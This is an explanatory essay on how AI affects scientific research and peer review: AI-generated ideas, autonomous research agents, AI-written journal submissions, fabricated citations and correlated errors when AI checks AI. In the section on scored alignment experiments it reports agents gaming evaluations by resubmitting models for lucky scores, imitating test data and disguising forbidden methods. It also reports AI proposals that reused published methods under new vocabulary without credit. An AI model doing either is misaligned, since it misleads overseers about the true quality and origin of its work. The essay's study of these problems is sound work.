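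The human ideas also scored low, with a final overall score of about 4 out of 10. The scores of AI and human projects overlapped a lot. Among eight example projects that Si and colleagues selected at random, the five AI projects scored between 2.3 and 5.0, and the three human ones between 3.0 and 5.3. Several participants turned their projects into paper submissions.

These results cover only ideas for prompting techniques, and the AI ideas came from a model released in June 2024, which is now very old. A newer model might judge feasibility better, and ideas that need a laboratory or months of data collection could fail in other ways. The people who carried out human ideas also worked about 20 percent longer on average, which may have helped their scores, although reviewers rated code quality the same for both groups.

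Evidence from newer models also favours human ideas, but the comparisons are weaker. *IdeaTaste* (2026) rated proposals from six LLMs 11 points below human papers overall. In execution, proposals that resembled a human paper trailed by 8 points, and those that resembled none by 15. However, reviewers thought 86 percent of the proposals and 39 percent of the papers were AI-generated, so prejudice against AI may have lowered the proposals' scores. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and 0.90 in execution. Neither result can replace an experiment in which people carry out randomly assigned ideas, and that experiment is well worth repeating with a current model.

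### Ideas that somebody had already published

A reviewer can mistake an old idea for a new one if they don't know the original. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was copied and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 newly generated proposals from the program that Si and colleagues had used, 4 proposals that they had published as examples, and 10 papers by The AI Scientist, an early system that wrote whole papers.

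The experts found 18 documents whose methods either matched earlier work step by step or borrowed large parts of two or three papers, without credit. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24 percent of all the documents. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the original researchers for the other six.

Two of the 12 were among the four published examples. One proposed a way to measure how uncertain an LLM is about its answer, and every part of its method had a counterpart in a 2023 paper. The AI had changed the vocabulary, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the overlap.

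People who expect to find copying may see it too readily, and authors may like to hear that others have borrowed from them. But the original authors didn't confirm copying automatically, and in four cases they lowered the experts' similarity score by two points or more. A bigger problem is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way, so the study shows that uncredited copying was common in these AI proposals but not that it was more common than in human ones. Still, the copying makes the AI's higher novelty scores much less impressive.

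The program had its own check for copying, which searched a database of papers and discarded only about 1 percent of proposals. To see why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had an LLM disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Two LLMs recognised the copying about 89 percent of the time when they were given the source, but only 51 and 69 percent of the time when they had to search for it themselves. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals it was given. The main difficulty was finding the right paper. LLMs have since become much better at this, as the Erdős problems showed, so today's tools would probably catch more.

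A copied idea may still be correct, and if somebody has already made it work, it is more likely to work than an untested one. But a researcher who spends 100 hours on it without knowing about the earlier paper ends up with no new discovery.

### Agents that do the whole study

AI agents can now run the experiments too. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Overworked peer reviewers are poor judges of such papers, so for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked people who had already spent months on the same question to judge the agents' work.

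One experiment took a research question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was how to describe and control the personas that LLMs adopt, and the second was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. It could search the web, but the answers weren't there. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

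They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, though the engineering was not at fault. People had to patch one software bug, but otherwise the agents repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their literature reviews impressed the authors, and their first hypotheses resembled those the authors had started with.

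The agents then tested these hypotheses on small datasets they made up or picked by hand, and dropped the hypotheses when the results were poor. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the bread example's terms, s was low, so a good idea could easily fail the test and become a missed discovery. The other agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

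An AI reviewer read the drafts over about 15 rounds and never accepted one. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again with a better experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make the papers look better, and the authors found a few minor results interesting.

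Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. The study also didn't test how well a person could do on the same questions in six days. Still, prejudice alone doesn't seem to explain the low grades, because the AI reviewer had also criticised the hand-picked data and the weak conclusions.

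A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did little better on the question about tables. It found a real dataset to work with but used up its budget in just over two days and made no new contribution. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

### When a program can keep score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in a study where a program scored each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults of language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or making claims that a source doesn't support. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score based on three to five public tests. It repeated this for up to 48 hours, sharing its results with four other agents.

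For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen, but none of the faults was eliminated. In two sets of runs that targeted the model's tendency to agree with mistaken users, for instance, the best methods closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, allowing each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. As with Ioannidis's ten teams, picking the best of many noisy results makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat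 the result as a direct comparison.

But a reliable score is what makes 150 attempts possible. At half an hour each, they take about 75 hours of training, less time than one person spent on a single idea in the study by Si and colleagues, and most of them can fail without wasting anybody's week. The persona agent could also have tried many approaches, but it had no score to show which was most promising, and an AI reviewer that rejects every draft doesn't provide one.

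The studies also had different goals. Kirgis and colleagues wanted an original contribution, while Chen and colleagues wanted a better-behaved model, however the agents achieved it. When the agents tried to stop a model from agreeing with mistaken users, 98 percent of their methods were variations on one published approach. A conference might reject such work for lack of novelty, but a company that wants to fix its model doesn't need the method to be new.

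AI agents can cheat even when their work is judged by a numerical score. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden method. None of these attempts became the reported solution, but agents that tried harder to avoid detection might have succeeded.

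Searching by score may also narrow the range of ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system, built by Si and others, that carries out AI research ideas automatically. According to *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), using the results to guide the search for ideas beat the standard methods, but training the model on those results could make its ideas less diverse. That tradeoff is reasonable when one good solution is enough, but not when the aim is to find new questions.

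Many research questions have no trustworthy score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in such work, AI agents may produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The two papers that Kirgis and colleagues tested were at least obviously bad. A better-written paper with the same hand-picked data would have been harder to reject, especially for a reader who hadn't spent months on the question.

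Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, let agents search for methods that do well on them, and then refine the best methods. Building the tests is a substantial part of the research. When the agents worked towards a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, so people had to find several ways of measuring each fault before the agents' search was useful.

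## Journals: more manuscripts for the same reviewers

When no program can score a piece of research, scientists mostly rely on peer review, in which a journal asks a few experts to read a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. The experts are usually unpaid and rarely repeat the experiments. They judge from the text whether the methods support the conclusions.

At *Organization Science*, a leading journal of management research, a managing editor first checks each manuscript for plagiarism and other basic problems. A deputy editor then decides whether it deserves a closer look. If it does, a senior editor who knows the topic better either rejects it without review (a desk rejection) or sends it to reviewers. Each reviewer recommends a decision and writes a report, which averages about 1,100 words. The senior editor then rejects the paper or invites the authors to revise and resubmit.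 A desk rejection takes some of an editor's time, while a full review also takes hours of work from several specialists.

According to figures Achim collected, submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20 percent in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30 percent, to 3.1 million. For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by 4 to 6 percent a year.

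Reviewers have not kept up with the growth in manuscripts. In one large submission system, journals more than doubled their invitations to reviewers over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. Twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate produce about the same number of reviews. LLMs can't have started this decline, because the share of invitations that led to a review at six ecology and evolution journals had already fallen from 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015.

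### What one journal found in its own files

Most studies of AI in publishing are limited to published papers. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) edit *Organization Science*, so for *More Versus Better* they also had access to rejected ones. They examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026.

The journal received 42 percent more submissions in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. The pandemic had raised submissions by only 20 percent. The 2022–23 period includes ChatGPT's first year, so if authors were already using it to write more papers, the 42 percent understates AI's effect.

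Gartenberg and colleagues estimated how much of the abstracts' text came from AI by running them through Pangram, a commercial detector that gives each text a score from 0 to 100 percent. In an independent test by two economists, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.5 and 4 percent of AI texts. The accuracy of its scores is less clear for texts that a person and an AI wrote together. Pangram supplied free credits and technical help for the study, which gives it an interest in the result. But the detector gave low scores to nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT, as an accurate detector should, including those by authors in countries where English is not the main language, whose writing other detectors have often wrongly flagged as AI-generated.

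The number of abstracts with little or no AI text fell after ChatGPT's release, while every category with more AI text grew. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI writing. The table shows what happened to papers submitted after the release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk rejections | Sent to reviewers | Invitations to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 1,550 | 329 (11.9%) |
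| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 471 | 101 (13.1%) |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 310 | 40 (5.6%) |
| Over 70% | 473 | 70% | 144 | 15 (3.2%) |

Editors handled about eight papers for each invitation to revise in the first group and about 32 in the last. Leaving out papers with no final decision yet hardly changes the comparison. Of the remaining papers, 12.4 percent in the first group and 3.5 percent in the last received an invitation. Papers that scored above 30 percent made up a quarter of the submissions and a ninth of the invitations. So the journal got some promising papers from authors who relied heavily on AI, but it had to read far more manuscripts to find each one.

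This doesn't prove that AI made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection disappeared. That suggests the heaviest AI users tend to submit weaker papers anyway, or that people turn to AI when a paper already has problems. The cause makes little difference to editors, who have to read the papers either way. Light use of AI did no visible harm, as the small difference between the first two rows could easily be chance.

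Universities probably contributed to the rise in submissions. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how often their staff published in a fixed list of journals, including this one. Gartenberg and colleagues identified schools that published much more in those journals after the ranking began, and matched each with a school that had a similar earlier record but a smaller increase. After ChatGPT appeared, submissions from the first group rose more, and all of the additional rise was in papers with AI writing. The pattern was weaker without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. The measure is rough, but it makes sense that people who get promotions or bonuses for the number of papers they publish would use an easier way to write them.

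The abstracts also became harder to read. Their average reading-ease score was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier. Gartenberg and colleagues call this a decline in writing quality, which slightly overstates the finding, because the score depends only on the length of sentences and words, and AI-written abstracts contained fewer hedges and passive sentences and more specific details.

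By early 2026, more than 30 percent of reviews also contained some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reports on the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that AI-written reports covered a narrower range of topics and focused more on theory and less on data. This is worrying because bad data can ruin a paper whose theory is sound, as the persona agent's hand-picked datasets did. The AI-written reviews had no clear effect on decisions, perhaps because editors ignored them and relied on the other reports.

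The journal coped by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, nearly all of them volunteers. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. A less prestigious journal might not find so many people willing to help.

These figures come from one journal in one field, and they measure writing and editorial decisions. Nobody tested whether the papers' findings were true. A journal that turns down more than four papers in five must reject a lot of sound work, and editors can also accept a false result. The figures are good evidence that heavily AI-written papers are less likely to impress an expert, but we can't use them to estimate how many errors are published.

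### Polished prose as a guide to quality

Before LLMs, writing a paper that even looked plausible took time and some knowledge of the subject. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that this effort acted as a rough filter because it discouraged people who had little to say. Editors could also treat careful writing as a sign of careful research.

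Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether that sign still works. They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. Among papers that people had written themselves, those with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a journal or conference by the end of the study. Among papers with signs of AI writing, the more complex ones were less likely to have appeared. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a major machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

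An editor who used sophisticated prose to decide which papers deserved attention would therefore tend to pick the weaker AI-assisted ones. In the rust example, this would be worse than not ranking the papers. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will fall back on an author's reputation or university. That would save time, but editors would miss discoveries by unknown researchers.

The two studies conflict on whether complex prose is a sign of good writing. Gartenberg and colleagues count it as bad, and at their journal, papers that were easier to read were desk-rejected slightly less often. In the preprints, complex prose by human authors was associated with success. Fields may prefer different kinds of prose. It would be unwise to use either measure to judge a single paper.

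Kusumegi and colleagues also found that scientists posted more papers to three large preprint archives after they began using an LLM: 36 percent more on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN. The researchers don't claim that the LLM caused all of the increase. They dated each scientist's adoption from the first abstract that looked AI-written, and someone who is already writing a lot of papers has more chances to produce one. The study ends in June 2024, so it doesn't cover the much stronger models available now.

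### References to papers that don't exist

Fabricated references are one kind of error that is easy to count. An LLM can invent a plausible title, attribute it to real researchers and cite it as a source. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues looked for such references in biomedical papers and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if no publication with its title existed.

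The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that a check of 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. That is about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Several reports call this a twelvefold increase. These rates imply a sixfold increase by 2025 and a tenfold increase by early 2026, so the twelvefold figure may count references instead of papers.

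*Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6 percent of the affected papers, or about 45, and none because of the references. They include 28 clinical trial studies and 79 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies and often guide doctors.

Topaz and colleagues did not establish that an LLM wrote each false reference. They also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts to people who need publications) in their letter, part of which appears in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. But people could also invent references before 2023, so the timing of the increase points strongly to AI.

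A false reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up the source, but it doesn't make the paper's findings false. Most of the affected papers, 2,564 of them, had only one or two false references, which might come from a careless author who asked an LLM to tidy the bibliography. The audit can't detect when an author cites a real paper for a result it doesn't contain, as with the missing lemmas in First Proof's second round. Such errors are probably more common and much slower to find.

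GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools, made a similar count for NeurIPS. In January 2026, it reported about 100 invented references in some 50 of the more than 4,800 papers at the 2025 conference, or about one paper in 100. The company benefits when people worry about AI errors, so its claims about how serious the problem is deserve some caution. The individual examples are easier to trust because anyone can search for the cited titles.

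Topaz and colleagues recommend automated reference checks before peer review, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Journals should do this because it takes little effort and spares reviewers a tedious job. But authors can run the same check and replace the invented titles with real ones they haven't read. Fabricated references would then become less common without the papers getting better, and editors would lose a useful sign of carelessness.

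### How cheaper papers could reduce verified knowledge

It seems obvious that too many papers will overwhelm a fixed number of reviewers. Achim makes the less obvious argument that making papers easier to write reduces the amount of knowledge that peer review confirms, even when the number of researchers stays the same and the editor makes the best possible decisions.

In his model, each researcher knows how promising her project is, but the editor doesn't. The researcher chooses the scope of her paper, for example how many experiments or datasets to include. The editor sees the scope and announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Researchers want a deep review because it is more likely to confirm their claims. Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when the average hour of reviewing confirms more knowledge.

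As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 strong papers, each with a 60 percent chance that its main claim is right, and 100 weak ones, each with a 20 percent chance. One day of review per paper confirms 63 percent of the correct claims, two days confirm 86 percent, and wrong claims never pass. Reviewers offer 200 days in total. An editor who could see which papers were strong would give each of them 1.55 days and each weak paper 0.45 days. This would confirm about 54.5 correct claims, compared with 50.6 if every paper got one day.

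The editor can't see which papers are strong, but she can reserve the longer review for papers that include an extra study. The longer review raises a correct claim's chance of confirmation from 36 to 79 percent. If researchers think a confirmed claim is worth 100 days of work, the longer review is worth 25.5 days to someone with a strong paper but only 8.5 days to someone with a weak one. So if the extra study takes 15 days, only researchers with strong papers will do it, and the editor can tell the two groups apart.

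Now suppose AI cuts the time needed for the extra study to five days. The weak researchers will do it too, unless the editor makes the two reviews similar enough that the longer one is worth no more than five days of work to them. The table shows the editor's best choice as the study takes less time.

| Work the extra study takes | Review of each strong paper | Review of each weak paper | Correct claims confirmed |
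|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.55 days | 0.45 days | 54.5 |
| 5 days | 1.33 days | 0.67 days | 53.9 |
| 1 day | 1.07 days | 0.93 days | 51.5 |
| None | 1 day | 1 day | 50.6 |

The reviewers work just as long in the last row as in the first, but they spend more of that time on weak papers. The editor could instead require three extra studies at five days each, which would keep the weak researchers away. But reviewers would then have to check all three, and the table leaves out that time. Achim proves that as production takes less effort, keeping a fixed gap between the two reviews eventually takes more reviewer time than any given limit allows.

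Reviewers may then make things worse by volunteering less. An average day of review confirms 0.27 claims in the first row and 0.25 in the last, so volunteering has become less worthwhile. In one version of the model, Achim assumes that the burden of reviewing grows with the square of the time people give. Reviewers would then offer about 190 days instead of 200, and the number of confirmed claims would drop to 49.

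The damage in the model comes from the editor being unable to tell strong work from weak. If she can see the quality of each project, these results reverse. She can use the first row's split however much work the extra study takes, and doesn't need to ask for one at all. Making research easier to produce then only makes it easier for researchers to take part, so confirmed knowledge and the reviewers' time either rise or stay the same.

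It is unclear how far this applies to real journals. The decline begins only once papers are easy enough to produce, and Achim doesn't estimate where that point is or whether we have passed it. The decline can also stop, as it does in the example when every paper starts getting the same review. Researchers also save time, so society might still gain overall. Editors at *Organization Science* desk-rejected 70 percent of the most heavily AI-written papers, which suggests that experienced people can still see much of the difference in quality.

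Two of the assumptions are also rather generous to authors. In the model, everyone wants a thorough review, but somebody with a weak paper may hope for a careless one. In the review process Achim works out in detail, reviewers never confirm a wrong claim, so there are no false acceptances. The model is therefore a better guide to missed discoveries than to the errors that worry most critics of AI-written papers.

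### Fees, quotas and better screening

If extra work no longer deters weak papers, a fee might. Suppose the extra study takes no work and the editor charges for the longer review. Any fee that researchers dislike as much as 8.5 to 25.5 days of work would keep weak papers out of the longer review and restore the result in the first row of the table. In Achim's model, the fee has to depend on the paper's scope. A flat submission fee affects who submits, but it can't separate the authors who do, because they pay the same whichever review they choose.

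Actual submission fees are usually flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals, in which 22.6 percent charged for submissions, with a median fee of $143. Even so, a flat fee could reduce the number of hopeless papers. At the rates in the *Organization Science* table, authors who wrote their own abstracts would pay about $1,200 in fees for each invitation to revise, and the heaviest AI users would pay about $4,500. But a university that pays bonuses for publications can easily cover the fee, while a researcher in a poor country may not be able to.

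Gartenberg and colleagues suggest a fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review at once, from a small amount for one paper to a large amount for ten. They worry about its effect on researchers with little money and on those who produce many good papers, and they present the idea as something to discuss.

A quota, which limits how many papers each author may submit, doesn't favour the rich. It also encourages people to send in their best work, which would raise the base rate. But a very good laboratory may have more good papers than its quota allows, and a paper mill can put a different name on each manuscript.

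In October 2025, the arXiv preprint archive adopted a narrower rule. Its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because generative AI had made them so quick to write. The rule protects the archive's readers and does not affect papers with new results. However, it also sends the surveys to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers.

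Better information about the quality of submissions would help editors more than any of these rules, if they could get it. In Achim's model, a reliable sign of quality before review lets the editor direct attention to strong papers without demanding extra studies, and it becomes more valuable as papers get easier to produce. Tools that check code or calculations would also save reviewers' time, though how well they work is a separate question.

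Ma proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind it. A reviewer could then check one link at a time instead of working out the argument from the prose. He compares it to the plans that mathematicians draw up before they formalise a long proof. The idea is appealing because the author does the work once and every reader benefits. But in most fields no program can confirm that the evidence supports the claim, and an LLM could fill in a convincing blueprint for a bad paper, so blueprints would make honest work easier to check but do little to keep bad papers out.

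None of these measures changes why people submit so many papers. Gartenberg and colleagues want universities to read candidates' work when deciding on jobs and promotions, and to disclose any bonuses they pay for publications. This would remove much of the reason to submit weak papers, but reading takes expert time too, so some of the checking would move from journals to hiring committees.

### Whether more papers could slow science down

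In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that producing papers is not what holds science back. The number of papers has grown enormously over the past century, but by several measures progress has stayed level or slowed. They say that using AI to write more papers is like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a tollbooth. The extra papers compete for the same readers, so it may be harder for a new idea to get noticed.

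They also worry about errors and shallow understanding. In earlier work, they found that hundreds of papers in some 30 fields were affected by a common mistake in machine learning, letting information from the test data slip into the training data. A model that predicts well can also delay the search for an explanation, just as astronomers could keep predicting the planets' positions by adding circles to a theory that put the earth at the centre.

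The largest study of AI in science, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), supports part of this. It used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But the AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics, and the scientists who followed up on them engaged with each other 22 percent less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards problems with plenty of data.

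This study offers little evidence about LLMs that write papers, because most of the "AI" in it is older machine learning, such as programs that classify images. Its measure of range also compares batches of AI-assisted papers with batches of other papers. AI-assisted papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, so science as a whole could cover as many topics as before, or more, even if these papers cluster together. The overall range would shrink only if scientists left other topics to work on the ones where these papers cluster. The scientists who adopted AI may also have been more ambitious or better funded from the start, although their advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

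There is also a good case that more papers are a gain. Many capable researchers have trouble writing in English, and their work may go unread because of it. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in output among scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, from 43 percent on arXiv to 89 percent on bioRxiv. For scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 24 to 46 percent. If the additional papers are as good as the earlier ones, they will include discoveries that the world would otherwise have missed.

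Kusumegi and colleagues also found signs that LLMs widen what scientists read. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26 percent more often, compared with people who came through Google, and chose papers with fewer citations. Scientists who adopted LLMs also cited slightly newer and less famous work. These findings are evidence against the idea that AI steers everyone to the same few papers, though reading more widely doesn't necessarily lead people to study a wider range of problems.

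So far, AI writing help has not made it easier to get into *Organization Science*. Teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language had a desk rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after allowing for readability and AI use, and AI writing did not narrow that gap. Their papers may have had problems that better English couldn't fix, such as a topic that didn't interest the editors. The help may still have saved them weeks of work or the cost of a translator.

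Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 the vocabulary became markedly more complex while the sentence structure became simpler. The change was greatest among authors in countries where English is not the main language. Lin and colleagues conclude that LLMs may help more people write science while making it harder for the public to read.

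Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about fields where a result matters only if other experts read it and build on it. Their argument is weaker where people can use a result without much reading, as with a repaired flaw in curl or a theorem with a formal proof. It is also hard to test for science as a whole, because most measures of progress depend on how often papers cite each other, which AI is also changing. A more direct test would be to try to reproduce the main results of random samples of papers with and without heavy AI writing, drawn from the same journals and years. If results from both groups could be reproduced equally often, the shortage of reviewers would be a better reason to find more reviewers than to want fewer papers.

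## Using AI to check AI

If there aren't enough reviewers, AI could do some of the reviewing. Google DeepMind's Aletheia already checks its own proofs, and an AI review of a whole paper can cost less than a dollar. But if the checker makes the same mistakes as the AI that did the work, it will approve those mistakes.

### Why the checker has to be different

Suppose a company has an LLM summarise 1,000 contracts, and 10 percent of the summaries, or 100, are wrong. A second LLM then checks them. If the contracts the first model got wrong are no harder for the second than the rest, and it misses 20 percent of the errors, 20 wrong summaries remain, or 2 percent of the total. Now suppose both models misread the same unusual clauses. The checker may then miss 60 percent of the errors, even if it is just as good at reading contracts in general. That would leave 60 wrong summaries, or 6 percent.

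The checker will also flag some correct summaries, and a person has to work out that each of these flags is wrong. The table is based on the assumptions that the checker flags 5 percent of correct summaries and that a person needs half an hour to resolve each flag.

| | Errors caught | Errors left | False alarms | Flags that are real | Human time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% | 47 minutes |
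| Checker with shared blind spots | 40 | 60 | 45 | 47% | 64 minutes |
| Independent checker, only 1% of summaries wrong | 8 | 2 | about 50 | 14% | 3.6 hours |

Even the worse checker saves a lot of work, since reading all 1,000 summaries at the same speed would take 500 hours. But the company sees only the flagged summaries, so it might be pleased to catch 40 real errors and never learn about the other 60. The last row shows that false alarms take up most of the effort once the first model makes few errors, even if the checker is as accurate as before.

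A third model that independently missed 20 percent of errors would cut the remaining errors from 20 to four, though it would nearly double the false alarms. If it missed the same kinds of errors as the other two, it would catch very few of those 20.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of LLMs to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. In a second set, of 349 models, most questions had more options, and the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

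Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, so using a checker from a different company helps a little. But the more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors, even when different companies had built them.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because people also fall for tempting wrong answers and the answer key may contain mistakes. Choosing the same wrong answer also isn't quite the same as approving it when another model proposes it, so Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. The grading model counted shared mistakes as correct, which gave weaker models too much credit. Stronger models got too little credit because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the grading model's own answer was wrong. A company that uses a small, cheap model to check a better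 one should therefore expect it to flag many correct answers as wrong.

The overlap was even greater in Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. If each of 15 models were right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

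But at least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. When the vote was wrong, some model was right about nine times out of ten. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason for a person to check the answer, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, every model gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to warn a person checking.

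### Finding mistakes in published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as incorrect formulas, faulty calculations and text that contradicts a table. One LLM listed possible mistakes, and a second checked the list to remove false alarms. The system did not judge subjective qualities, such as whether a paper was original or well written. Checking each paper cost less than 50 cents.

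The researchers checked 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83 percent). That averages more than four real mistakes and about one false alarm per paper. By comparison, about 15 percent of the problems that AI analysers listed for curl in 2025 were real. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers considered 86 of them potentially substantive. In one paper, a single error in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

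Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or faulty text conversion, which in one case dropped a square root sign. A reader can quickly dismiss these by checking the paper. However, the researchers tested their own tool, so an independent check would be more convincing.

The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that team members had co-written, and the system found 60 percent of them, so a paper that passes may still contain errors. Because the researchers devised these mistakes themselves, the test doesn't show how well GPT-5 would find its own mistakes. The evidence on shared errors suggests it would do worse.

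Across 2,500 papers, the number of flags per paper rose over time. At NeurIPS it rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and at ICLR, another leading AI conference, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. If 83 percent of flags are real mistakes and the system finds 60 percent of all mistakes, the average NeurIPS paper had about five mistakes in 2021 and about eight in 2025. This estimate is rough because the 60 papers all had at least one serious-looking flag, and the system may not be equally accurate for every year.

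The increase in flags is not good evidence that AI causes mistakes, because authors may have been more rushed, reviewers busier, and papers more complicated. Longer appendices explain at most some of the increase, since flags also increased in the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers.

The system also suggested corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the corrections were right. Bianchi and colleagues give the success rate as 75.8 percent, so if an author accepted every suggestion, about one in four of the changes would be wrong. The success rate falls to 65 percent if we include the mistakes for which the system offered no correction.

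### What happened when conferences tried it

At ICLR 2025, AI commented on the reviews instead of the papers. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system privately suggested ways to make vague criticisms more specific or to reword rude remarks. It could also point to a passage in the paper that answered the reviewer's question. Reviewers were free to ignore the feedback.

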